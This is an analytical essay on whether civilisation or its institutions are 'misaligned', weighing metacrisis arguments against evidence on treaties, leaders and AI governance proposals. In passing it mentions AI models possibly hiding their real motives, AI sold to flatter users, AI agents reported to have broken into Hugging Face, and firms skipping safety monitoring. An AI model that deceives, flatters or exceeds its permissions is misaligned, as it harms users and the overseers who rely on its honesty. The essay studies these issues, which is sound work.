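Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is that everyone might have an AI adviser that understands politics and warns them when their rights are at risk. But good advice doesn't solve every collective action problem. Many video makers and viewers already regret short, addictive videos, yet a maker who switches to something better loses the audience. Giving every maker and viewer a loyal AI would not change that. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI that faithfully serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with other people's interests.

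Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and states will have stronger AI than individuals. Today a person can outwit a large company, because the company's reasoning is no better than that of the best person working on the case. But a cheap personal AI is unlikely to beat the most powerful one a company can afford. A company's AI systems can also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal ones represent people who want different things. Kulveit thinks that personal AI would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to preserving their power.

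One commenter suggests that the state could give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative in a huge parliament with fixed rules. That would address the gap in strength, but a government would have to want to do it. Duvenaud doubts that governments will let people use AI that is very good at organising protests against them. Governments might keep the best systems for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted versions.

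Even honest advice could harm the people who take it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets out a model in which people who rely on an AI adviser can gradually become less able to get what they want without it, even though their goals haven't changed.

### Taxing AI

Davidson thinks people could tax AI's earnings at more than half and share out the money. So that people don't depend on the government's goodwill every year, he suggests giving everyone a lump sum of capital and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. For scale, Norway's oil fund divided equally would come to roughly $350,000 per person, and 3% of that is about $10,500 a year. That would usefully supplement a Norwegian wage, but to replace wages, the AI economy would have to yield far more per person than Norway's oil has.

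Collecting the money is difficult. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI systems are not taxpayers under existing law. Governments could therefore lose payroll tax just as more people needed support. In the United States, income and payroll taxes have supplied about four-fifths of federal revenue in recent years. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI services come from a foreign company. A tax on robots is easy to collect because robots stay where they work, but competition keeps the profits from them low. The lasting profits come from the AI, and the company can record those abroad by charging its local branch a licence fee. In the simulation, a levy aimed directly at those profits works better.

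A government must also want to share what it collects. *Position* proposes a token tax and recommends passing it soon, before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens' needs. But a later government could repeal the law, and citizens would then need some other way to resist.

### Noticing in time

A slow process gives people time to respond. Davidson thinks they will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the scenario shows society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out conflict between social groups and the possibility that fear of AI will itself cause an upheaval, as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

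This criticism is fair, because people do resist technologies that threaten their jobs. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and its chances depend on when it comes. A general strike would badly hurt any government in 2026, but it would be useless in an economy that ran without workers. Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose influence slowly and then quickly, for example through a coup after much of the military has become automated. People might notice the slow loss and put up with it because each step made them richer.

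When Davidson tried to make the strongest case for the scenario, he imagined that people would not want to hear the truth. In his version, companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down the risks, politicians say their country has to keep up, and anyone who raises the alarm seems to be attacking everyone else's way of life. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because people who expect long and comfortable lives have a strong reason to protect them.

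## What the cases share, and whether the claim can be tested

If civilisation itself is misaligned, its worst harms should usually have three features: other people in the same position would have done the same, new rules brought no lasting improvement, and the causes could have arisen almost anywhere. The seven cases compare like this:

| Case | Would others have done the same? | Did new rules change the result? | Was the cause general? | Result |
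|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient collapses | unclear | unclear | partly | people damaged their land, but this rarely explains a collapse by itself |
| Farming, early states and war | mostly | sometimes | yes | the best historical evidence that harmful practices can spread |
| Lead, CFCs and carbon dioxide | mostly | yes for lead and CFCs, not yet for carbon dioxide | yes | two lasting repairs and one failure so far |
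| Synthetic fertiliser | probably | yes, in Denmark | yes | enormous benefits, and harms that farmers can reduce |
| Nuclear weapons | often | yes, in part | partly | deep cuts, but the rivalry continues |
| The race to build AI | mostly, so far | too early to tell | yes | rival companies have grown alike and paused only briefly |
| Economies that no longer need people | unknown | unknown | it would be | a forecast with no close precedent |

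Carbon dioxide comes closest to having all three features. The bans on leaded petrol and CFCs are the clearest exceptions.

### What recurs and what does not

In nearly every case, much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the decision. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who bear all the harm from a bad decision usually change it, so the harms that last will mostly be harms to others. Estimating how often externalities lead to lasting damage would also require counting the ones that people dealt with early, which few historians write about.

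Distrust between rivals appears in fewer cases but explains more. Warring states, nuclear powers and AI companies have all kept doing something they knew was dangerous because they expected their rivals to keep doing it too.

But some of the harms didn't depend on competition. Ethyl was at first the only company selling the lead additive in America, and a monopoly can profit from ignoring harm to others just as a competitive firm can. On Rapa Nui, rats contributed to the loss of the palms by eating their nuts. Competition has even helped limit carbon dioxide emissions by making solar panels cheap.

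The number of people responsible and the speed of repair vary just as widely. A few companies made CFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fuel. Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after the first warning, but early farmers' descendants took thousands of years to regain the height their ancestors had lost.

### One name for many problems

Cases this different may not belong under one name. Ngo objected to "Moloch" on similar grounds, and research on "polycrisis" offers an alternative. *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023) traces the word to Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern, who argued in the 1990s that the most vital problem was the way many problems were bound up together, rather than any single threat. European leaders later used the word for the migration, financial and Brexit crises. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers at the Cascade Institute in Canada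 and the historian Adam Tooze, who wrote *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* for the Financial Times, spread it further.

*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* quotes a definition of polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems". Crises can become entangled without having a common cause. For example, a war can raise grain prices, and expensive bread can start riots in a country not involved in the war. Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses Report* (2025) accordingly lists many separate stresses, such as ageing populations, closer contact between people and animals, and a food supply that relies on a few species.

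Schmachtenberger could reply that a broad category is useful if it points to a remedy that works for many of its members. Doctors call hundreds of different diseases cancer because cells multiply out of control in all of them, and some treatments work against many of them. Penalties for breaking an agreement might be a remedy of this kind, since they have helped to protect irrigation canals as well as the ozone layer. But they would not have stopped the rats, and a remedy for rivalry probably would not do much about harms that a monopoly would also cause.

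### No aligned civilisation to compare with

When Wilberg posted his talk on an online forum, Robert Bunge, a college teacher, asked whether history contained any "properly aligned civilizations" and how their alignment had worked. He also asked whether "civilisation" meant all of humanity or only the West. Wilberg replied that he had similar doubts about the word and had changed it to "global system" in the written version. But that version, *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, uses both terms.

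The term "global system" makes it clearer what is said to be misaligned, but it makes comparison harder because there is only one. It also weakens the historical evidence, because the Maya kingdoms and Rapa Nui were not part of today's global system. Their troubles show at most that smaller societies had similar faults.

The best answer to Bunge is that alignment is a matter of degree. A nurse can tell that a fever has gone down without having met a perfectly healthy person. Similarly, we can compare Denmark before and after it restricted nitrogen, or Tikopia with Rapa Nui, and ask which arrangement served people better. Such comparisons can show that some arrangements are worse than others, and perhaps that the worse ones are more common, but they can't show that civilisation as a whole is misaligned.

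### Dismissing belief in progress

Wilberg's suggestion that civilisations reward people for approving of them makes the claim hard to refute. Anyone who presents evidence of progress may be told that they believe in progress because the system encourages them to.

Sometimes this suspicion is justified, as it was with the lead industry's research. But Patterson refuted that research with measurements, not by pointing out who had paid for it. An incentive to believe something is a good reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't make the belief false. Anyone can check the measured fall in child deaths, whatever they think of modern civilisation.

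The suggestion also seems to make a wrong prediction. If civilisation rewarded belief in progress, we would expect most people to overestimate how much the world has improved, but Rosling found that most people underestimate it. Bad news attracts readers, and warnings about the metacrisis have found a large audience, so there are rewards for pessimism too. A supporter could answer that the beliefs of powerful people are the ones that matter. That would be easy enough to test by asking company directors and government officials Rosling's questions.

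### Cases that people choose because they fit

*Navigating polycrisis* observes that research on past environmental crises tends to focus on a few famous collapses, and that the results usually can't be generalised to other places and periods. Schmachtenberger's list of ruined societies and the Consilience Project's list of harmful products have the same weakness.

Critics of the metacrisis idea choose their cases too. They cite the Montreal Protocol because it worked. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise a review that instead gathered every study it could find that measured a treaty's effects, 224 in all. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their authors intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security mostly had no measurable effect, though researchers have studied some of them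 too little to tell. (Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* wrongly describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist.)

Choosing cases more systematically makes the ozone treaty look unusual, roughly as Schmachtenberger would expect, so it doesn't help the optimists' argument.

### Cooperation in a crisis

A common objection is that governments cooperate when it matters. They have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, banned chemical weapons and protected the ozone layer. Tooze describes how people have improvised their way past several great depressions, developed vaccines and avoided nuclear war. But he warns that such fixes rarely change the underlying trends, so tension builds even as people get better at coping.

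This is a milder form of Schmachtenberger's argument that repairs don't last, and it is true of some cases but not others. A bank bailout may leave bankers as reckless as before, but the ban on CFCs did change the underlying trend. The air over Antarctica now contains less of the chlorine that destroys ozone.

People also can't count on a crisis to bring cooperation. In past health emergencies, some states refused to share data, tests, drugs or vaccines, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*. In a discussion of what might follow a global AI crisis, Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, concludes that past crises have often produced some kind of governance, but not reliably a good kind. The result depended heavily on what institutions had prepared beforehand.

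### The charge of unfalsifiability

Writers who predict that AI will destroy humanity face a similar charge of explaining away the evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) bring this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say that people accuse them of working to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute.

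Barnett and colleagues object that the book makes no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than the one that kills everyone, and that its theory can fit any evidence. If today's chatbots are friendly, for example, they might be hiding their real motives. By that reasoning, the critics say, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

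One reader answered that both logical arguments and observations count, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That is reasonable, but a logical argument depends on its premises, and people can test many of those early. There is also more to observe now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after the essay appeared.

The complaint about missing predictions applies less to Schmachtenberger. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a machine that nobody has built, but institutions have existed for thousands of years, and researchers can study many treaties, companies and states.

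The complaint that a theory can explain away any evidence applies more strongly to him. If a repair works, he can say that it is temporary or has caused a new problem. If people are content, he can say that the system has taught them to be. His prediction that civilisation will destroy itself also has no date. Adding one would not help much, because decades of survival are weak evidence about the yearly risk, as they are for nuclear war. A useful test has to rely on smaller failures that happen often.

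### A version that could fail

The claim becomes testable if it is narrowed. The narrower claim is that when most of a decision's downsides fall on outsiders, or rivals can't hold each other to their promises, serious harm will usually continue whoever is in charge, until new rules or cheaper alternatives change the incentives. If different fields also share causes, as the metacrisis idea requires, their failures should get worse and better at about the same time.

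| What changes | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders, but not their incentives | harm to outsiders stays about the same | harm often falls or rises sharply under a new leader |
| The rules, but not the leaders | harm falls if the new rules make it unprofitable | rules without penalties work just as well, or penalties make no difference |
| Conditions over time, in many fields at once | failures in different fields rise and fall together | each field follows its own course |

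Whoever runs the test has to specify in advance the harm, how it will be measured and over what period. To test the strongest version of the claim, they would also have to follow successful repairs for several decades and count how many later failed or led to an equally serious new problem.

### Replacing the leaders

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, tested whether it matters who is in charge by measuring how closely changes in a country's economic growth matched changes of leader. Some of the match is bound to be luck, because a leader may happen to serve during a boom. So they shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping the length of every term, and compared each shuffled history with the same growth figures. Only three of the shuffled histories matched growth better than the real one did.

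One study estimates that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. It found no effect in countries that had always been democracies, perhaps because voters choose leaders of similar quality or because other institutions limit what a leader can do. It also examined the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies and found no clear effect on eight of nine measures, including cash flow and return on assets.

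The result for companies seems to support the structural claim, but competition alone can't explain it. Berry and Fowler also found that coaches account for roughly 21% to 30% of the variation in how often professional and college sports teams win, even though few rivals compete harder than sports teams and they all play by the same rules. Companies may simply hire very similar leaders. The test also can't reliably detect small effects, such as 5% of the variation.

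More importantly, growth and profit don't measure harm to outsiders. A new chief executive could halve a company's pollution without changing its profits. *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies* found that, in large American companies that release toxic substances, plants near the chief executive's hometown release less pollution per unit of production than the same company's other plants. Wang and Yu, in a preliminary paper from 2020, found that after a woman replaced a man as chief executive, companies released fewer toxic substances and less greenhouse gas, and received fewer environmental penalties.

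Both findings count against the prediction that leaders make no difference to outsiders. Neither is conclusive, because a board that already plans to cut pollution may be more likely to appoint a woman, and a company could protect the boss's hometown while polluting as much as ever elsewhere. The hometown finding also partly supports the structural view, because it suggests that executives can often reduce pollution but do so mainly where it would affect people they care about.

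### Changing the rules

The treaty review is the broadest evidence on new rules. Outside trade and finance, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature governments could choose that seemed to make a treaty work better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. The fishing example would lead us to expect this, since watching a village overfish doesn't make overfishing less profitable unless someone then fines the village.

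Some treaties may even do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of all, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences if they break them. Such governments then benefit from signing whether or not they comply.

One of their results fits the structural claim less well. Treaties seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Negotiating and signing may therefore change what governments consider acceptable before any penalty applies.

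The review is still only a rough test, because governments choose which treaties to join, and their leaders change while the treaties are in force. Following the same managers through a change in the law would be more convincing. DuPont's change of position on CFCs is close to this, but it involves only one company.

### Do failures rise and fall together?

Suppose the severity of the failures in field i is g + eᵢ, where g is a cause that affects every field and eᵢ is everything that affects only that one. If the eᵢ are independent and vary equally, the correlation between any two fields is

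r = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e)).

If the shared cause accounts for half the variation in each field, r is 0.5. If there is no shared cause, r is zero.

A positive correlation would not prove Schmachtenberger right, though, because crises that cause one another also happen together. Solving one problem could help distinguish the two explanations. If a war has caused a famine, ending the war should ease the famine, but if both come from some deeper flaw, that flaw would remain after the war and the famine could continue.

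Counts of floods, epidemics, banking crises, armed conflicts and other shocks in 175 countries offer only limited support for the idea that crises are becoming more entangled. Different shocks struck the same country in the same year more and more often between 1970 and 2000, but the trend then stopped, and in most regions it reversed. Better record-keeping may explain part of the earlier rise. Many of these shocks, such as earthquakes, are also poor measures of institutional failure because they happen in well-run countries too.

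Slow failures are harder to count. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* points out that it can be difficult to say where a long transformation ends and a crisis begins. A researcher who dates the climate crisis from 1990 and one who dates it from 2015 could get different correlations from the same history.

Cooperation has not risen and fallen at the same time across fields either. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs, and the superpowers agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, while carbon dioxide emissions kept growing. In 2026 the CFC treaty was still working, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that any shared cause is weaker than the problems particular to each field.

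The most ambitious attempt to map the connections is about "Anthropocene traps", from the name some scientists use for the age in which people have transformed the planet. Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, define such a trap by three criteria:

- it grew out of something that was useful at first;
- it is harming people's well-being around the world, or researchers have suggested that it will;
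- some mechanism makes it hard to escape.

Antibiotic resistance is their example of how a trap develops. People invent a useful drug, its use spreads around the world, the early signs of resistance go unnoticed, and by the time the harm is obvious it is very hard to reverse.

The group held seminars and workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre and settled on 14 traps, including overconsumption, nuclear weapons, misinformation and automated systems that stop serving human needs. They judged that 12 of these might already have reached the stage that is hard to reverse. They then considered how each trap affected each of the others, a total of 182 combinations. They judged that one trap made the other worse in 45% of the combinations, weakened it in only 3%, and had no overall effect in the rest.

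If these judgements are right, problems often make each other worse, as polycrisis researchers believe. But the judgements aren't evidence of a single cause, because Jørgensen and colleagues describe five different ways in which traps become hard to escape. Nuclear weapons are a trap mainly because nobody can uninvent them. Overconsumption is a trap because shoppers live far from the places where their goods do damage, which would be true even if companies didn't compete.

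But the judgements can't serve as a test. Ten of the paper's authors proposed the traps, and three of them rated them, consulting the others when they disagreed. The criteria also include only things that have gone wrong or might, so the list can't show how many useful inventions never became traps. Jørgensen and colleagues call their work a first step and invite others to scrutinise it.

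## What follows for the governance of AI

Governments have to decide how to govern AI before anyone can settle whether civilisation is misaligned. They may not need to settle it, because a harm with a structural cause can have a narrow remedy. Crowded cities spread cholera in the 1800s, but engineers stopped it with sewers and clean water, without making the cities less crowded. A harm caused by one person can also have a structural remedy. Even if a reckless driver is the whole cause of a crash, a speed bump may do more than a warning to prevent the next one.

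The AI race could also have narrow remedies. OpenAI's rivals can save computing power by skipping the kind of monitoring it has introduced. If researchers developed monitoring that needed very little computing power, companies would still race, but they would have less reason to skip it. The Montreal Protocol was similarly narrow. It protected the ozone layer and left the rest of the economy much as it was.

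If only some institutions are misaligned, governments can find out where AI companies profit from risking other people's safety, and pass laws to stop it. If most institutions drift towards harm unless people keep correcting them, those laws also need permanent inspectors, secure funding and regular revision. If civilisation itself is misaligned, the laws will only delay the harm, and people will also have to change how they make collective decisions. The delay would still be valuable, so someone who holds this view should oppose a narrow law only if it would make deeper reform less likely, for example by persuading voters that the problem was solved.

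### Binding rules

A rule removes the incentive to cheat when the expected penalty is larger than the gain. In the fishing example, a village gains 2 by overfishing while its neighbour holds back. If monitors catch half of all cheats, the fine has to be more than 4. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 20. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a smaller penalty.

States face the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a government may refuse to limit its own AI if it can't check that its rivals are doing the same. One way to check is "compute accounting", which means confirming that the work a data centre declares accounts for all the computing its chips did. Another is to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that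 many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but that inspectors inside data centres could often substitute for them. Letting in foreign inspectors was a problem for the Baruch Plan too, and inspectors in data centres might also steal trade secrets.

Liability law gives companies a reason to prevent damage by making them pay for it. This works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts should award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, so that companies pay for the risk while they can still afford to.

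Britain wants to begin with shared standards. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announces that Andy Burnham will use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
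- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham conceded that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Even so, Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. That spares British companies a cost their rivals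 would not pay, but it also means Britain will ask other countries to accept rules it has not yet adopted.

The G20 may not want many new rules. In September its members agreed on the "Carolina principles", which recommend using existing rules for each industry and adding new ones only for novel issues, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Michael Kratsios, one of the two American officials who announced them, had rejected global governance of AI in February. Britain could argue that AI capable of improving itself is a novel issue. It could also build on the ministers' statement from the same meeting, which includes a section on standards for AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026).

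A bigger weakness is that the announcement of the Compact mentions no penalties, and Poirier and Hoffman's review suggests that most treaties need them. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) take encouragement from how people have governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. But the nuclear treaties that limited the superpowers' arsenals have mostly lapsed, so that record supports modest hopes at best.

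CFCs were easier to control than carbon dioxide partly because few companies were involved. Only a handful of companies can train frontier AI models, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Members of a compact could refuse to sell chips and computing power to anyone outside it, much as members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading in CFCs with outsiders. This would fail if China could make enough good chips for itself, or if the United States stayed out.

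Amodei also wants binding national laws. His November essay outlined five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development of frontier AI. Schmachtenberger would expect companies to weaken such laws once compliance began to cost them money, though the bans on leaded petrol have lasted.

### A world authority

If people can't trust rivals to restrain themselves, they could give one authority the power to restrain everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make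 in a kitchen from ordinary materials.

The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a terrible weapon. The lack of global coordination is close to what Schmachtenberger describes, but a lone murderer would be dangerous even in a world without races or perverse incentives.

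The policing would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use the kitchen bomb. To have a 90% chance of stopping all of them, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He uses the tag to illustrate what prevention might take, and warns that the same system could help a despot stay in power.

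That danger would be worse under a world government than under a national one. Its subjects could not flee abroad and would have no freer country to compare it with. With automated police and soldiers, such a tyranny could last a very long time.

According to the strongest version of the structural claim, institutions damage people's interests whoever runs them. If that is true, giving all the power to one institution, a world government, would hardly help. It would end competition between states, but competition is not the only cause of harm. Soviet planners had no rivals inside their own economy when they diverted two rivers to grow cotton, and the Aral Sea lost most of its water as a result.

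An authority could have much narrower powers. The American committee behind the first draft of the Baruch Plan wanted to control uranium rather than people. An AI authority could likewise license the largest data centres and regulate nothing else. That would work only while dangerous AI needs large data centres. If people could run it on a home computer, the authority would have to search homes. Part of the case for strict rules now is therefore that they could prevent a later need for Bostrom's surveillance tags.

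### The third attractor

Schmachtenberger expects current trends to end either in a series of catastrophes or in a dictatorship that prevents them. In *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, Wilberg explains that the alternative, the "third attractor", has to be realistically reachable from the present world and solve coordination problems through better collective decisions, without too much central power. He thinks those decisions would probably also require "cultural enlightenment". Wilberg thinks AI governance has concentrated on preventing catastrophe and neglected the risk of dictatorship. He would give more weight to AI advisers for public decisions, AI that helps people cooperate, and research on how someone might use AI to seize power.

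Taiwan is Schmachtenberger's example of better collective decisions. Activists and officials there created vTaiwan, a system for public consultation, after students occupied the parliament in 2014. It uses Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's, but can't reply. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that every group supports. A 2015 consultation on Uber began with one camp for the company and one against it, but both wanted drivers to carry proper insurance. The government used this and other points of agreement in its new rules. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, about 80% of which had led to some government action.

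However, the government did not have to act on the results, and it used vTaiwan less in later years. In 2024 the digital ministry instead texted randomly chosen people, inviting them to discuss fraudulent online advertisements. About 450 took part, in small groups with an automated moderator. That summer the parliament passed a law that requires large platforms to check who is paying for advertisements.

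A team mostly from Google DeepMind has tested whether AI can do more of the work. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator that they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four stages:

1. About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
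2. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the program holds an imaginary election among them.
4. The group members rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the machine revises it.

To compare the machine with people, the team had one person in each of 75 groups write a statement, with a bonus if the group preferred it. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The people writing the statements had some training but were not professional mediators.

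The team also asked people where they stood before and after the discussions. The gap between the shares for and against a proposal widened by about eight percentage points on average, so groups moved towards agreement. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change. But groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so mediation itself may matter more than the use of AI.

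In groups that disagreed, people in the minority made up 29% of the members, and the machine gave their opinions a weight of 29% in its first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so it did not simply side with the majority. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The team measured opinions immediately after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. The machine also can't check facts, so a misinformed group may get a well-written statement that repeats its mistake.

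So far researchers have mostly proposed extensions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that 1,000 people could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for agreement at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could check each stage, which would be much easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions. The team has not shown that this works, and worries that large groups may get bland statements.

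Even with a mediator, people have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save people time, but it would also hand over to AI one of the few kinds of influence they would still have if AI took over most of their work.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic criticism from the scholar Volpe, that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with real deliberation. In politics, one side sometimes needs to win. It would also be awkward to use a mediator built by Google DeepMind in a discussion of how to regulate Google.

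The main objection is that these tools help people who disagree about what to do, whereas rivals in an AI race may already agree that the race is dangerous. Each still gains by continuing, and a statement that everyone likes doesn't change that incentive unless it leads to a law with penalties. The third attractor would also be stable only if societies that deliberate well could withstand competition from societies that don't, which neither Taiwan's consultations nor the British experiments could test.

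### What obedient AI would leave unsolved

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that even if AI does what it is meant to do, people still have to decide whom it should serve. A system may perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, yet advance one group's goals at the expense of others. For example, a program that tells police where to patrol may do what the police want while residents of those areas have little chance to correct its mistakes.

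If the Ethyl Corporation had owned a perfectly obedient AI in the 1920s, the AI could have helped it sell more leaded petrol and argue better against the bans. An AI that obeyed the law and the official experts instead would have done little better, because the experts had found no good grounds for a ban. If two villages fishing the same lake each told an obedient AI to maximise their catch, they would empty the lake sooner.

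If institutions tend to cause harm, AI that serves them will help them do it faster and more cheaply. If they have mostly brought progress, obedient AI should bring more of it, and the remaining problems are ordinary ones. In both cases people need AI they can control, because an AI that ignores its owners would also ignore better laws.

### Redesigning AI and institutions together

Edelman and colleagues call for "full-stack alignment" because they think information about what people value gets lost as it passes through institutions. For example, a user may want meaningful contact with friends. A recommendation program measures this as time spent on the site, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue, none of which distinguishes friendship from compulsive scrolling.

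"Full-Stack Alignment" attributes this partly to how AI researchers and economists represent values. A ranking of preferences shows what people chose but not why, so it doesn't distinguish an addiction from a considered choice. A written principle such as "be helpful" can mean almost anything. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which are meant to include the reasons behind a choice and to separate lasting values from impulses and slogans.

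One example is the "moral graph", which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tested on the question of how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion:

1. A participant says what the chatbot should do. Some gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible".
2. A language model interviews the participant about what matters in choosing a good answer. People who had started from the Bible talked about letting the girl consult trusted mentors, or about how the choice related to her own faith and conscience.
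3. Participants see pairs of such values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser in this situation.
4. A program turns these judgements into a network of values and works out which ones people consider wisest. A company could then use those values to choose the chatbot's answers.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win, which is impressive for such a divisive question. But the designers decided that slogans and means to an end don't count as values, so a participant who sincerely thinks the Bible should settle the matter might feel that the interview had watered down a clear answer.

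A fair procedure for choosing values also gives a company no reason to follow them. Edelman and colleagues propose intermediaries that bargain on behalf of thousands of users. An intermediary would pay an AI company according to how much those users benefited by their own standards, instead of paying for subscriptions. This would change the company's incentives directly, if someone could measure the benefit. But if payment depends on a score, companies will learn to raise the score without benefiting users more, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to design a score that resists this. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

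### What to do first

People who expect powerful AI soon object that there isn't time for any of this. Tessler, Evans and colleagues praise the way American patients, doctors and officials redesigned the rules for sharing out donated kidneys, but that took 20 years. The AI Security Institute wrote in its letter that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Amodei thinks even one or two extra years spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, governments and donors should put nearly everything into rules and research that could work within a few years.

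Supporters of deeper reform answer that narrow fixes will keep failing and that waiting is risky. If powerful AI arrives while institutions are misaligned, whoever controls those institutions will have much stronger means of resisting change, so reform would be harder after the emergency than before it. AI might also speed up reform. The Habermas Machine drafts statements in seconds, although legislatures would still have to debate and pass the laws.

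A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year. Narrow rules would halve it immediately. Deeper reform would take 20 years and then reduce it to 0.1%. These are the chances of getting through 50 years:

| | If the rules last | If the rules fail after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | 36% |
| Narrow rules only | 61% | 40% |
| Deeper reform only | 65% | 65% |
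| Both | 79% | 72% |

With these numbers, reform matters more than the rules, even if the rules last. But rules that fail after ten years still help, because they protect people during the reform.

The result changes if most of the danger comes early. Suppose the risk is 10% a year for five years and negligible afterwards. Rules that halve that risk would raise the chance of survival from 59% to 77%, while a reform that takes 20 years would come too late to help. The dispute is therefore largely about when the danger will come and how confident anyone can be that reform would succeed. Governments have passed narrow rules that worked, but nobody has yet built the third attractor. Together with the AI Security Institute's warning, this is a good reason to put rules with penalties first.

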